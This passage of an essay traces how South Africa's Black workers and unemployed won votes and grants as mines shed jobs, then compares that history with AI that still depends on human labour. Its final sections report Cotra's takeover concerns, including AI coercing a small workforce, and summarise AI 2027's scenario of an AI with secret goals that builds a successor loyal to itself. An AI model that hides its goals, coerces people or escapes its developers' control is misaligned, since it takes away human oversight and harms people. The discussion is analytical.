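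IndustriALL's *9 August* (2007), an anniversary article by a global union federation, calls the strike a "decisive catalyst" in the struggle against apartheid. Moodie's account makes this hard to accept, because it describes a change in national politics strengthening the workers, and not the other way round. After the strike, the union had to start again almost from scratch on Anglo American's mines, and managers told Moodie that they had got their mines back. The union recovered in 1990, after the government had legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. Black miners around Welkom began refusing to let white miners jump the queue for the lift. Fights broke out, white miners often refused to go underground, and managers needed union officials to restore order. Companies that had resisted the union for years then hurried to recognise it.

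### Why business came to accept democracy

*Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), by the political scientist Elisabeth Wood, gives the most developed argument that pressure from below ended apartheid. Wood compares South Africa with El Salvador, which also became a democracy through negotiation, after a civil war. She argues that the rich in both countries had relied on the state to keep labour cheap by force. They therefore had more reason than most wealthy people to fear majority rule, because voters would be very unlikely to keep controls such as the pass laws.

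Years of strikes, boycotts, sabotage and sanctions changed what business stood to gain from apartheid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns 100 a year under apartheid when the country is calm, and would earn 80 under a democracy that raised wages and taxes. Its owners therefore support apartheid. If unrest cuts their earnings to 70, they would prefer democracy, unless they thought the new government was likely to take the company. A one-in-four chance of that would lower their average earnings under democracy to 60, so they would still resist. If a constitution that protects property reduces the chance to one in twenty, the average rises to 76 and they will support a settlement.

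Business leaders then pressed the government to negotiate. The settlement gave the Black majority the vote, and in return the ANC accepted a largely market economy and constitutional protection for existing wealth. Wood thinks such a bargain was possible because the two sides depended on each other economically. Factory owners and workers could both expect to earn more once production resumed, which is often not true of opposing sides in a civil war.

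In this argument, people's usefulness as workers matters only because it gives both sides something to gain from peace. Anyone who can disrupt business can cause the losses that push owners towards a settlement, and Wood describes the people who mobilised in South Africa as "black workers and the unemployed".

Wood's argument also suggests that unemployment might have helped to end apartheid, because employers who needed each worker less would have found democracy easier to accept. She distinguishes employers who control workers through pass laws and police from those who can rely on workers' fear of losing their jobs, which is strongest when many people are looking for work. By the 1980s South African employers had little difficulty finding unskilled workers, so they could give up the pass laws more easily than in earlier decades, when mines and farms had struggled to recruit.

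The timing is a problem for Wood's argument. The township uprising began in mid-1984, and by mid-1986 the government had largely put it down by declaring a state of emergency and arresting tens of thousands of activists. Yet President F. W. de Klerk did not legalise the ANC until 1990. Wood answers that the army could contain the unrest but not end it, so business had to expect more of it. That is plausible, but other causes may have mattered as much during those nearly four years.

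### Lenders, armies and the end of the Cold War

Foreign lenders had power that did not depend on anyone's labour in South Africa. In September 1985 the government suspended repayments of principal on its foreign loans for four months, to stop money from leaving the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Black Mine Union Ends Strike in South Africa* reported the suspension, and also that the miners' union was going to court to stop a company from sending a few hundred dismissed strikers to the homelands. The head of the central bank was in New York at the time, explaining himself to American officials.

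The lenders, however, were dealing with a country that had been in revolt for a year. Wood likewise attributes the tighter sanctions that followed to the repression of 1986. Outside pressure made the revolt more expensive for white South Africa, but foreign governments and banks would have had much less reason to act if township residents had stayed quiet.

Military stalemate explains the settlement in El Salvador, where guerrillas had fought the army to a standstill, better than the one in South Africa, where the government could still suppress an uprising. Stalemates in neighbouring countries' wars probably mattered more for South Africa, because they made settlements across the region easier to reach.

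The end of the Cold War better explains the date. De Klerk legalised the ANC and its ally, the South African Communist Party, in February 1990, three months after the fall of the Berlin Wall. With Soviet power collapsing, white leaders had less reason to fear that majority rule would bring communism, and could expect the ANC to bargain from a weaker position. This helps to explain why negotiations began in 1990 rather than 1987, but not why a government that still firmly controlled its army wanted to negotiate at all.

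### Revolt in the homelands

By the late 1980s the government could not ignore the people of the homelands, although they should have been easy to ignore if Black South Africans' power had come mainly from their work. Evans attributes this partly to rising unemployment and partly to the state's own expansion of secondary schooling in the new homeland townships. Together these produced a generation of educated young people who had little prospect of a job and increasingly opposed the system.

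The state had also banished political activists to settlements such as Sada and Ilinge, where they worked secretly with young people, using sports clubs and education projects as cover. Women hid activists and carried messages and sometimes weapons. In the Ciskei and Lebowa especially, young people, students, workers and women's groups helped to build the United Democratic Front, a national alliance of organisations opposed to apartheid.

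They put pressure on the state by making the homelands more expensive to run. Homeland governments paid officials, police and soldiers well to keep their loyalty, and had to spend more on repression as protest grew, with Pretoria covering much of the bill. Civil servants went on strike, and soldiers seized power in Transkei in 1987 and in Ciskei and Venda in 1990. South African troops reversed a coup in Bophuthatswana in 1988. Transkei had been the first homeland to become independent, but its new ruler, Bantu Holomisa, sided with the ANC, which the homelands were meant to weaken.

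This evidence counts against the idea that only useful workers have power, with two qualifications. Some of the pressure came from people whose work the state badly needed, such as the clerks and soldiers who ran the homelands. The government could also use poor people against one another. It secretly armed and trained Inkatha, the Zulu nationalist movement that governed KwaZulu, to fight supporters of the ANC, and it helped set up vigilante groups elsewhere. Protest remained dangerous even during the negotiations. In 1992 Ciskei soldiers fired on a peaceful march at Bhisho, the homeland's capital, killing 29 people and injuring more than 200.

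### How much of the power came from work

Workers won the wage increases of 1973 mainly because employers needed their labour. That need was also a major reason they won union rights in 1979, though the government granted those partly to improve its standing abroad. The pass laws ended less because of workers' bargaining power than because millions of people had moved or tried to move without permission.

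The vote is harder to explain, but disruption was probably the most important cause. It continued through the 1980s despite mass arrests and gave foreign lenders and governments a reason to act. People with jobs caused much of it, but township residents and homeland youth without jobs contributed too. Outside allies then made repression more costly. The need for Black workers mattered most in making a settlement attractive. If white-owned businesses had not needed these workers, strikes would have cost the businesses nothing, and they would have gained less from peace. White South Africans might then have tried for longer to keep the homelands as separate countries, even with sanctions and unrest.

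People without jobs shared in the victory partly because the opposition rejected the government's distinction between useful and superfluous people. In 1979 the unions refused to exclude migrants, and the ANC demanded a single citizenship for everyone. In 1994 a pensioner in Dimbaza could vote on the same terms as a gold miner. The settlement protected existing wealth and provided no jobs, but people without work could now vote for the government that decided their pensions.

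## Lesotho and the former homelands after the mines cut jobs

When people in the homelands got the vote in 1994, the gold mines were already cutting the jobs that supported many of them. The mines had also relied for decades on men from Lesotho, a small independent kingdom surrounded by South Africa. Unlike most dismissed miners from Lesotho, those from the homeland of Transkei were now South African citizens. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much a claim on the state helps people who have lost their jobs.

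### From half a million jobs to ninety thousand

Gold-mine employment peaked in 1988, the year after the miners' strike. The table's figures for 1988, 2000 and 2023 come from The Outlier (2025), a South African data publication, and the figure for about 2018 comes from Engineering News' *South Africa's 112 000 gold mineworkers earn R30bn yearly*. The last row comes from the United States Geological Survey's review *South Africa*, which reports that gold accounted for 19 percent of the country's 473,484 mining jobs.

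| Year | People employed on the gold mines |
| --- | --- |
| 1988 | 536,000 |
| 2000 | 217,000 |
| About 2018 | 112,000 |
| 2023 | 94,000 |
| 2024 | About 90,000 |

The decline may have paused since then. Minerals Council South Africa's *Mining resilient as it adds 3,000 jobs in 2025* (2026) reports a modest rise in gold-mining jobs in 2025, when gold prices were historically high. According to Stats SA's *Quarterly employment statistics (QES), March 2026* (2026), mining as a whole employed 474,000 people in March 2026, and the latest increase came mainly from coal and other minerals.

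The losses are harder to divide between Lesotho and Transkei. *Mine lay-offs fuel poverty* (Latela) cites figures from the recruiting agency TEBA showing that the number of men from Lesotho on South African mines fell from a peak of about 125,000 in the late 1980s to 35,000 in 2010. *A Century Of Migrant Labour In The Gold Mines Of South Africa* (Harington, 2004) counts 480,000 Black gold miners in 1988 and reports that Lesotho, Transkei and Mozambique together supplied more than 60 percent of the workforce from 1989 to 1996. At the 1988 peak, that share would be about 290,000 men. If Mozambique sent around 50,000, Transkei must have sent more than 110,000, nearly as many as Lesotho. This is a rough estimate, partly because TEBA's figure includes mines other than gold.

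Harington also gives a total of 180,000 for 1995. This is hard to reconcile with the 217,000 people The Outlier reports for 2000, because the industry was shrinking. The 1995 figure may cover a narrower group of workers.

### Price, depth and ore

Nearly three quarters of the jobs lost between 1988 and 2023 were gone by 2000. Between 1988 and 2000, the gold price fell by more than a third, from roughly $440 an ounce to $280, while wages and other costs rose. Many shafts became unprofitable.

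The mines kept cutting jobs after the gold price recovered and rose far above its old level, so the price cannot explain the later losses. Gold averaged $2,388 an ounce in 2024, 23 percent more than the year before, yet gold output fell by almost 7 percent and the mines shed 2,348 jobs in the last quarter, according to African Mining Market's *Business-friendly policy environment needed to arrest decline in mining employment* (2025). By then the companies had dug out most of the gold that was easy to reach. Each tonne of ore yielded 13.7 grams of gold in 1970 and 2 grams by about 2018. The remaining ore lies very deep. BusinessTech's *Iconic South African industry cut over 440,000 jobs* cites an estimate that 68 million ounces were left in 2023, enough for 27 years of production, but much of it is expensive to extract.

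Machines account for a smaller part of the decline. SADOCC's *Ex-mineworkers search for new livelihoods* (2011) lists a shift to less labour-intensive mining among the reasons companies sent men home to Lesotho. But if machines had been the main reason, gold output per worker should have risen sharply. It rose only from about 1.1 kilograms in 1988, when South Africa produced a little over 600 tonnes, to about 1.2 kilograms around 2018, when it produced 138 tonnes.

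Those figures leave out some progress, because it takes more work to produce the same amount of gold from poorer ore. Dividing output by grade suggests that the industry processed about 70 million tonnes of ore in both 1970 and 2018, with far fewer people in 2018. But some of the later ore was old waste that companies reprocessed on the surface, which takes little labour and lowers the average grade, so the gain underground was probably much smaller.

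Deep gold mining is hard to mechanise because the gold lies in a thin, sloping sheet of very hard rock, often less than a metre thick and in places more than three kilometres down. Miners crouch in a space barely higher than the sheet, drill holes with hand-held machines, blast the rock and scrape it out. Larger machines need more headroom, so miners have to dig out and hoist barren rock along with the ore. Heat and rock bursts, in which the stressed rock breaks violently, make the work harder. Companies mechanised some of the clearing and transport, but on many mines the drilling stayed manual.

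When a shaft closed, it stopped producing anything, so the miners lost their jobs and the state lost revenue. A maize farmer who bought a combine, by contrast, still had a harvest to sell and could pay tax on it. The mines' decline therefore shows what happened to people after an employer left, but it is poor evidence of what an economy can afford to share when machines take over production and output keeps growing.

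### Lesotho without the mines

For most of the twentieth century, up to half of Lesotho's adult men worked in South Africa at any one time, according to the Migration Policy Institute. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of a rural development project in Lesotho, the anthropologist James Ferguson cites a 1970s estimate that the average rural household got about 70 percent of its income from wages earned in South Africa and 6 percent from crops. Development agencies nevertheless planned for Lesotho as if it were a country of farmers who lacked roads and markets.

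After the mid-1980s, the mines mostly stopped hiring new recruits from Lesotho. Men who already had jobs had to behave like permanent migrants, in the Migration Policy Institute's words, whether or not they meant to return. When older men were dismissed, their households lost mine wages, and sons who would have followed their fathers underground could not get a first contract.

Economists usually measure the effect on Lesotho by comparing remittances with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced inside the country. African Arguments' *Why Lesotho’s remittance ‘safety net’ was never really its own* (2026) puts remittances at 236 percent of GDP in 1987. Remittances can exceed GDP because GDP excludes earnings abroad, but a figure this high probably includes wages that miners spent in South Africa. SADOCC cites a World Bank figure of up to 67 percent in the 1990s, and Afrobarometer's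 *Many Basotho eye jobs in South Africa but most favour limited in-migration* gives about 24 percent for 2023. The definitions may differ, and part of the fall reflects growth in Lesotho's own output, but mine wages became much less important.

The African Arguments article also tested whether remittances had worked as insurance, rising when drought or a bad harvest struck Lesotho. It found no sign of this in the national figures. Individual families may well have helped each other in bad years, but national totals could miss this. Foreign aid did not quickly replace the lost remittances. It showed no measurable change until 1998, ten years after remittances began to fall, and donors may then have been responding to that year's political crisis.

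Garment factories became Lesotho's largest private employer. The African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American law of 2000, let them export to the United States duty-free. At their height they employed around 50,000 people, mostly women, and paid them much less than miners earned. The number of Basotho miners, meanwhile, had fallen by 90,000 by 2010. So the factories replaced perhaps half the jobs and a smaller share of the income, and the wages often went to different households. Cross and Cliffe note in *A comparative political economy of regional migration and labour mobility* (2017) that women's factory work also changed migration inside Lesotho, since women now had a reason to leave their villages for the towns.

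This employer depended on foreign decisions as well. In April 2025 the United States announced steep tariffs on Lesotho's exports. Orders dried up, factories closed or cut shifts, and the government declared a two-year state of disaster as unemployment passed 30 percent. The United States renewed the law in 2026 but guaranteed access for less than a year, too short for most buyers or investors to plan around.

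The government's income held up better than household wages because Lesotho belongs to the Southern African Customs Union, whose members pool their import duties and divide them by a formula. Lesotho's share has provided around half of government revenue in many years, and most of the money comes from South Africa's trade. Although Lesotho had no claim on South Africa's budget, it had a treaty right to some of the duties South Africa collected. This income varies widely and fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis.

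In 2004 Lesotho used its own revenue to start an old-age pension of 150 maloti a month for people aged 70 and over. This was remarkable for so poor a country, but it was a fifth of South Africa's pension, which was then R740 a month (one loti is worth one rand) and started at 60 for women and 65 for men. Most dismissed miners would have to wait decades to qualify for Lesotho's pension, and they might not live that long, because AIDS had reduced life expectancy to well under fifty.

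The World Bank's *Lesotho Poverty Assessment* (2019) found that the national poverty rate nevertheless fell from 56.6 percent in 2002 to 49.7 percent in 2017. Nearly all of the improvement was in the towns. In the countryside, where most miners' families lived, about six in ten people remained poor.

Some former miners have joined the unemployed men from Lesotho, South Africa and other neighbouring countries who dig illegally for gold in disused shafts, where rival groups often fight. Others hoped for compensation from their old employers for lung disease, which they could claim even if they were not South African. Mining companies agreed to a R5 billion settlement, and a trust began handling claims in 2020. Newsday, a Lesotho newspaper, later reported that South Africa had indefinitely suspended claims from Basotho and other foreigners because the claims were difficult to verify.

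### How South Africa's pension became equal

Parliament created the South African pension in 1928 for white and Coloured people. It left Africans out partly because it assumed that relatives in the reserves would look after them. Wolpe thought this same family support kept wages low. Parliament included Africans in 1944 at a much lower rate, and the gap at first widened under apartheid. Homeland governments later administered their own citizens' pensions with money from Pretoria. Payments often came late, and officials stole some of them.

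From the 1970s the government narrowed the gap by raising Black pensions and letting inflation reduce the real value of white ones. It equalised the rates in 1993, the year before the first democratic election, so Black votes cannot have been the direct cause. The government had been trying for years to win some Black support and make the homelands look credible, and by 1993 it was negotiating with the ANC and expected Black people to be able to vote soon. Once they could, any party would have found it very hard to cut the pension.

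The elected government extended support to children in 1998. The older grant for single parents had hardly reached African families, and some homelands had never paid it. The new child support grant started at R100 a month for each poor child under seven, and the government raised the age limit in stages to eighteen. The grant now reaches about 13 million children.

Working-age adults got nothing unless they were disabled or had recently lost a job covered by unemployment insurance. In May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with almost no income. It was meant to last six months, but the government kept renewing it.

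| Grant | Who can receive it | Monthly amount in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old-age pension | People aged 60 and over with low incomes | About R2,190 |
| Child support grant | Caregivers of poor children under 18 | R530 |
| Social Relief of Distress | Adults from 18 to 59 with almost no income | R370 |

The official food poverty line, the cost of enough food for one person, was R796 a month that year. A pension could feed almost three people, but the people who would once have gone to the mines received the least, the relief grant, which was too small to feed one person.

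### What the pension changed in households

Anne Case and Angus Deaton (1998) studied the pension in *Large Cash Transfers to the Elderly in South Africa*, using a 1993 national survey of about 9,000 households. The pension paid roughly twice the median income per person in African households. Old people often lived with their children and grandchildren, so the money also reached many poor children. Case and Deaton compared how families spent pension money and other income, allowing for differences between households with and without old people. They concluded that "a rand is a rand", because they found little difference in how families spent the two.

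*Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (Duflo 2003) used the same survey and found that the recipient did matter. A child's height reflects nutrition since birth. The older children in the survey had spent their first years before the Black pension rose in the early 1990s, while the youngest had lived only since the increase. If the pension improved nutrition, the youngest children should have done better relative to the older ones in households with someone old enough to receive it than in other households. Duflo found that a pension paid to a woman raised girls' height for their age by more than one standard deviation, a very large effect. It did little for boys, and a pension paid to a man had no similar effect on girls or boys.

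Both results can be true, because a grandmother could give more of the food to a granddaughter even if the family divided its spending among food, schooling and other things in much the same way. Duflo's exact estimate is somewhat uncertain because it depends on comparing different households at one point in time. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and the finding matters for the homelands, where women had long raised children on whatever money arrived.

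Economists have disagreed about whether the pension discourages work. In *Public Policy and Extended Families* (2003), Marianne Bertrand, Sendhil Mullainathan and Douglas Miller also used the 1993 survey and found that working-age adults living with a pensioner worked less. But the survey largely missed people who had left home to work. In *Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers* (2009), Cally Ardington, Anne Case and Victoria Hosegood avoided this problem by following the same households over several years in a rural part of northern KwaZulu-Natal, much of it in the former KwaZulu homeland. When a household gained a pension, its working-age members became about three percentage points more likely to have a job, mainly because some migrated. The pension could pay for the journey, and a grandmother with an income could look after the children.

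This is the stronger evidence, because it compares the same households over time and counts members who were away. It also suggests that families were still using the homeland as a base from which to send workers out, now with the state's help. But a gain of three percentage points is small in places where most working-age adults had no job.

### The former homelands today

The Maximin's *An Economic History of the Homelands*, an essay based on a master's dissertation, reports that 47 percent of South Africans lived in the homelands in 1991 and that about 29.5 percent now live in the same areas. The two counts may not match exactly, but they are consistent with a large movement to the cities after the pass laws ended. By 1990, up to 80 percent of homeland men between 25 and 50 were away at any one time, and many could take their families with them once the laws were gone.

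Those who stayed live far from most jobs. The Maximin calculates that the separate pieces of the homelands lay an average of 186 kilometres from the nearest large city. The old borders no longer exist in law but still affect services. Schools five kilometres inside a former homeland have 8 percent more children per teacher than schools outside it. Chiefs still control much of the land, and in KwaZulu-Natal a trust under the Zulu king holds almost all of the former homeland. Cross and Cliffe cite the economist Samir Amin's view that the reserve economy has outlived apartheid because the distribution of property has changed so little.

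South Africa's official unemployment rate reached 33.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to SAnews' *SA official unemployment rate rises to 33.6%* (2026), which reports 8.5 million people looking for work and 16.7 million employed. Including the 3.7 million who wanted work but had given up looking raises the rate to about 42 percent. This wider measure suits the former homelands better, because there is little point in looking for work where nobody is hiring. In the Eastern Cape, which includes the former Transkei and Ciskei, even the official rate has been close to 40 percent in recent years. The province gained 13,000 jobs in the second quarter of 2026, which is welcome but small compared with the number of people out of work.

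Grants replace much of the lost income. In national household surveys from the early 2020s, more than six in ten households in both the Eastern Cape and Limpopo received at least one grant, compared with about half nationally. Limpopo contains Venda, Gazankulu and most of Lebowa, but both provinces also include towns and farms that were never in a homeland, so these figures probably understate how far the former homelands depend on grants.

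According to The Outlier, employment on the platinum mines rose from 85,000 in 1988 to 183,000 in 2023, replacing fewer than a quarter of the jobs lost in gold mining. Migrants from the former Transkei took many of the platinum jobs. In August 2012 police shot dead 34 striking platinum miners at Marikana, north-west of Johannesburg, and many of the dead came from the Eastern Cape.

### Why this was not an experiment

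One group got grants and the other did not, but the two populations differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of citizenship. Lesotho had about two million people and few other industries, whereas the former homelands joined the largest economy in the region, with banks, factories and a broad tax base. Their people could also legally move to Johannesburg. A family from Transkei might therefore have done better than one from Lesotho even if South Africa had paid no grants.

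Independence also allowed Lesotho, as a separate and very poor country, to negotiate for foreign aid, customs revenue and duty-free access to the American market. Dimbaza's factories lost their state subsidies after 1994 and most of them closed, while Lesotho's garment industry was about to grow.

The populations also overlapped. In a 2003 survey in Lesotho, 37 percent of people had a relative working in South Africa, 26 percent had one who had settled there, and 18 percent admitted to having South African identity documents. After 1994, South Africa also offered permanent residence to long-serving foreign miners. The Central Bank of Lesotho's *Emerging trends in the migration of Basotho Miners* recounts that this offer worried officials in Lesotho, because a miner who settled in South Africa with his family might stop sending money home. Residence could be valuable to the miner, since South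 Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in *Khosa v Minister of Social Development* (2004) that permanent residents could receive social grants on the same terms as citizens.

Qwaqwa would be a closer comparison to Lesotho than Transkei. It borders Lesotho, in the same mountains, and most of its people speak the same language. But the forced removals of the 1970s had left it much more densely populated than Lesotho, with less land.

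### A share without work

Ferguson returned to the region's surplus population in *Give a Man a Fish* (2015). He argues that governments should stop treating wages as the normal source of income and everything else as a temporary substitute. Employers in southern Africa have not needed the labour of much of the population for decades, and he doubts that training or economic growth will change this soon. If he is right, these people will go without an income for the rest of their lives if they can get one only by finding work.

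Ferguson therefore argues for paying them on different grounds, as part-owners of the country's wealth. He calls this payment a *rightful share*. It does not depend on work, just as a shareholder receives a dividend without working for the company, and it is not charity, which the giver can withhold. Generations of people built South Africa's wealth, including miners who died or fell ill extracting its gold, and no one now alive can claim to have made it alone. Ferguson concludes that every member of society owns part of it. Proposals to share wealth produced by AI often rest on a similar idea of common ownership.

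Ferguson's argument gives a miner's unemployed grandson a claim to a share even if nobody needs his work. It is less clear who owes him that share if he lives in Lesotho. His grandfather may have mined the same gold as a man from Transkei, so a claim based on past work should also hold in Lesotho, but states pay grants mostly to their own residents. Ferguson recognises that membership is a difficulty, and nobody has yet built an institution that would solve it for Lesotho.

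Tania Murray Li, also an anthropologist, asks in *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010) what decides whether surplus people survive. She studies rural Asia, where companies and governments often want land but have no use for the people living on it. Li argues that employers may not need the unemployed as a reserve of future workers, so capitalism may not keep them alive, although Marxist writers had tended to assume it would. Governments, she argues, can let people die slowly of hunger and preventable illness without deciding to kill them. Where governments do protect people, she finds that social movements, political parties, officials or reformers have usually fought for it, and the result varies from place to place.

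South Africa's history supports Li's argument rather well. The same state let children die of malnutrition in Dimbaza in 1969 and was paying equal pensions 24 years later, although the economy needed unskilled workers less by then. Revolt, publicity and negotiation brought about the change. People still had to fight for support after they had the vote. In the late 1990s the Eastern Cape's government stopped the disability grants of tens of thousands of people without warning, and many got them back only after lawyers took the province to court. Lesotho's pension is harder to explain this way because its government introduced it without any comparable revolt, although that government was elected and old people voted.

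A serious objection to both writers is that grants have kept people alive without giving them work or much power, and the evidence on work mostly supports this. Pensions helped a few people find jobs elsewhere, but the former homelands still have very few employers. Ferguson can reply that he never promised jobs and that a decent income would be worth having without a job, but that reply is weaker when the income is R370 a month.

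The objection is only partly right about power. Grant recipients cannot stop production the way miners did for three weeks in 1987, and refusing a grant would hurt only themselves. But they can vote, go to court and organise, which has worked better for protecting existing grants than for winning new ones. In 2002 a government committee recommended a basic income of R100 a month for everyone, but the cabinet did not adopt it. Unemployed adults did not get a grant of their own until 2020, when the government introduced one because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

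## AI that still needs human hands: scenarios of temporary dependence

South Africa's gold mines and maize farms relied on large numbers of workers for decades and then needed far fewer. Some writers on AI expect a similar change on a much larger scale. In their scenarios, AI systems overtake people at almost every kind of thinking while robots are still clumsy, scarce or unreliable. The AI systems can plan nearly anything but need human workers to carry out the plans, until robots take over that work too.

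### What software cannot do for itself

An AI model is a program that runs on chips in data centers. The chips need electricity and cooling, and the power plants, cables and buildings wear out. Running more copies of the model eventually takes more chips, which take many steps of physical work to make. Workers mine very pure quartz, others turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories etch circuits into the wafers. Construction crews then build more data centers and power plants. Machines help at every step, but if all the people stopped working, the electricity would fail and even an AI that could reason very well would shut down.

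In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone based on this dependence. She defined *self-sufficient AI* as a population of AI systems, with its supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted something more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people disagree about whether such AI already exists.

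Whether an AI counts as self-sufficient depends on what people have built. If it could run a power plant through robots but human crews still do the job, it is not yet self-sufficient. Cotra expects the delay between AI being able to do such work and doing it to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

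Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone partly because it bears on human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon stop running. But she also thinks AI systems could take control of the world while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. So this dependence might keep people alive for a time even after they had lost control.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy on a farm

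AI would become self-sufficient in some sectors before others. In a later article in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that any sector of the economy might pass through, using farming as her main example. If nobody could do farm work today, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero. If farmers kept working but lost their machines, she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because output depends on people and machines working together.

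The table uses invented numbers to show how this could change. At each stage, people and machines together produce 100.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 0 | 8 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 8 |
| Parity | 10 | 8 |
| Well past parity | 75 | 5 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

*Adequacy* is the first point at which machines can produce anything by themselves. *Parity* comes when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would raise output. Cotra compares it to chess, where a human paired with a computer is now "pure deadweight".

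Workers can stay productive long after they stop being indispensable. If machines alone could produce 75% of a farm's output and workers added the other 25%, the farmer would still employ them as long as they cost less than the output they added. But a strike by every farm worker, which today would stop all production, would then stop only a quarter of it. The workers would have lost most of their bargaining power while they were still worth hiring. Something similar happened to the strong young men who loaded sacks of maize in the Western Transvaal when farms adopted bulk handling and combine harvesters.

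Supremacy also depends on what it takes to keep people working. Cotra describes it as the point where their work no longer justifies the trouble of dealing with them or the food that keeps them alive, which is part of what this history has called the upkeep cost.

Cotra applies the stages to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest. The first is AI research, where she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, and expects it to do so within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, comes later because it requires building enough robots and other machinery. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. It could then use human physical labour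 to build robots for itself, and might need people for only another year or two.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars for years, thinks this is far too soon. He puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. The two argued about it on Twitter, and in 2026 Asterisk magazine published a longer debate between them, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

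Much of the disagreement is about whether robots mainly lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra leans towards brains. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, she says, so an AI clever enough to operate them would have bodies to use from the start. Lee doubts that those bodies are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors to record much of what a hand feels, so they don't have the data to train robots on it. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as radar and laser scanners do for the poorer vision of self-driving cars.

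Lee's other big worry is repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, even if it does the job perfectly on the first day. He gives the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots he watched carrying lunches around a university campus. They seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough.

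Lee draws a similar lesson from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Ten years ago its software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Now that the cars work, Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. He therefore allows ten to twenty years between the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person and the hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones that would replace human workers.

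The third problem is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of people in Taiwan who know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong would be gone. Cotra answers that companies would profit from training AI on these tasks, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand. She also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the missing details by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

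Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when ordinary companies develop them, but weaker evidence about Cotra's scenario, in which AI systems far better than any human engineer design the robots and plan the factories. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably solve the problem eventually, but he thinks it might need a different kind of technology, much as no aircraft can perch on a branch like a bird. Cotra sees the same possibility as a reason for shorter forecasts, because AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This part of the dispute depends on how quickly a superhuman scientist could invent things, and no one has ever observed one.

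Repair seems the hardest of Lee's points to answer with intelligence alone. Engineers can simulate how a motor will wear, but they find out whether it lasts ten years partly by running it for a long time.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra and Lee agree more about what happens before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing unskilled physical work while an AI tells each of them what to do. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way, at least in theory, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

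Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra guesses that the AI systems of 2026 depend on tens of millions of workers. She thinks the number could fall to thousands once millions of robots were doing most of the physical work, with people doing the remaining tasks, as they do in highly automated factories. Lee first suggested tens of millions, then said it might be millions or hundreds of millions, but far more than thousands.

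His reason is that the work robots could not do would be spread across many places. A robot might do 99 percent of the work in a Chilean mine, but somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest. Others have to climb telephone poles, cut timber or pull cables through crawl spaces elsewhere. A few thousand people could perhaps cover the total hours, but they could not be everywhere the work came up.

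Estimates for a single industry show how much the number of people still needed depends on which workers are counted. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) calculate that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, plus about 40,000 to build the factories. These figures are closer to Cotra's thousands than to Lee's millions, but they leave out the people who make the motors, mine the metals and keep the power on, who are the main subject of Lee's argument.

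The number of people AI systems still need affects how much power people have, as well as forecasts. If the systems needed tens of millions of people in every part of the world, they would need something like the cooperation of society. Cotra warns that if a few thousand were enough, the systems might manage with people they had coerced or who willingly took their side. They could then carry on even if everyone else refused to help.

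Workers might lose bargaining power even while AI systems still depend on human labour, because AI could guide other people through the same work. A technician who is the only person able to fix a machine is hard to replace. If an AI can talk anyone with steady hands through the repair, that technician becomes easy to replace, even though a person still has to do the work. Similarly, South Africa's gold mines needed miners during the 1987 strike but could replace the strikers.

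### AI 2027: from construction worker to obsolete in about a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author is a former OpenAI researcher, describes temporary dependence in unusual detail. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. By late 2027, OpenBrain's AI does almost all of the company's research and has secretly developed goals of its own. A committee learns of the warning signs and votes six to four to keep using the AI. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI designs a more capable successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to the company.

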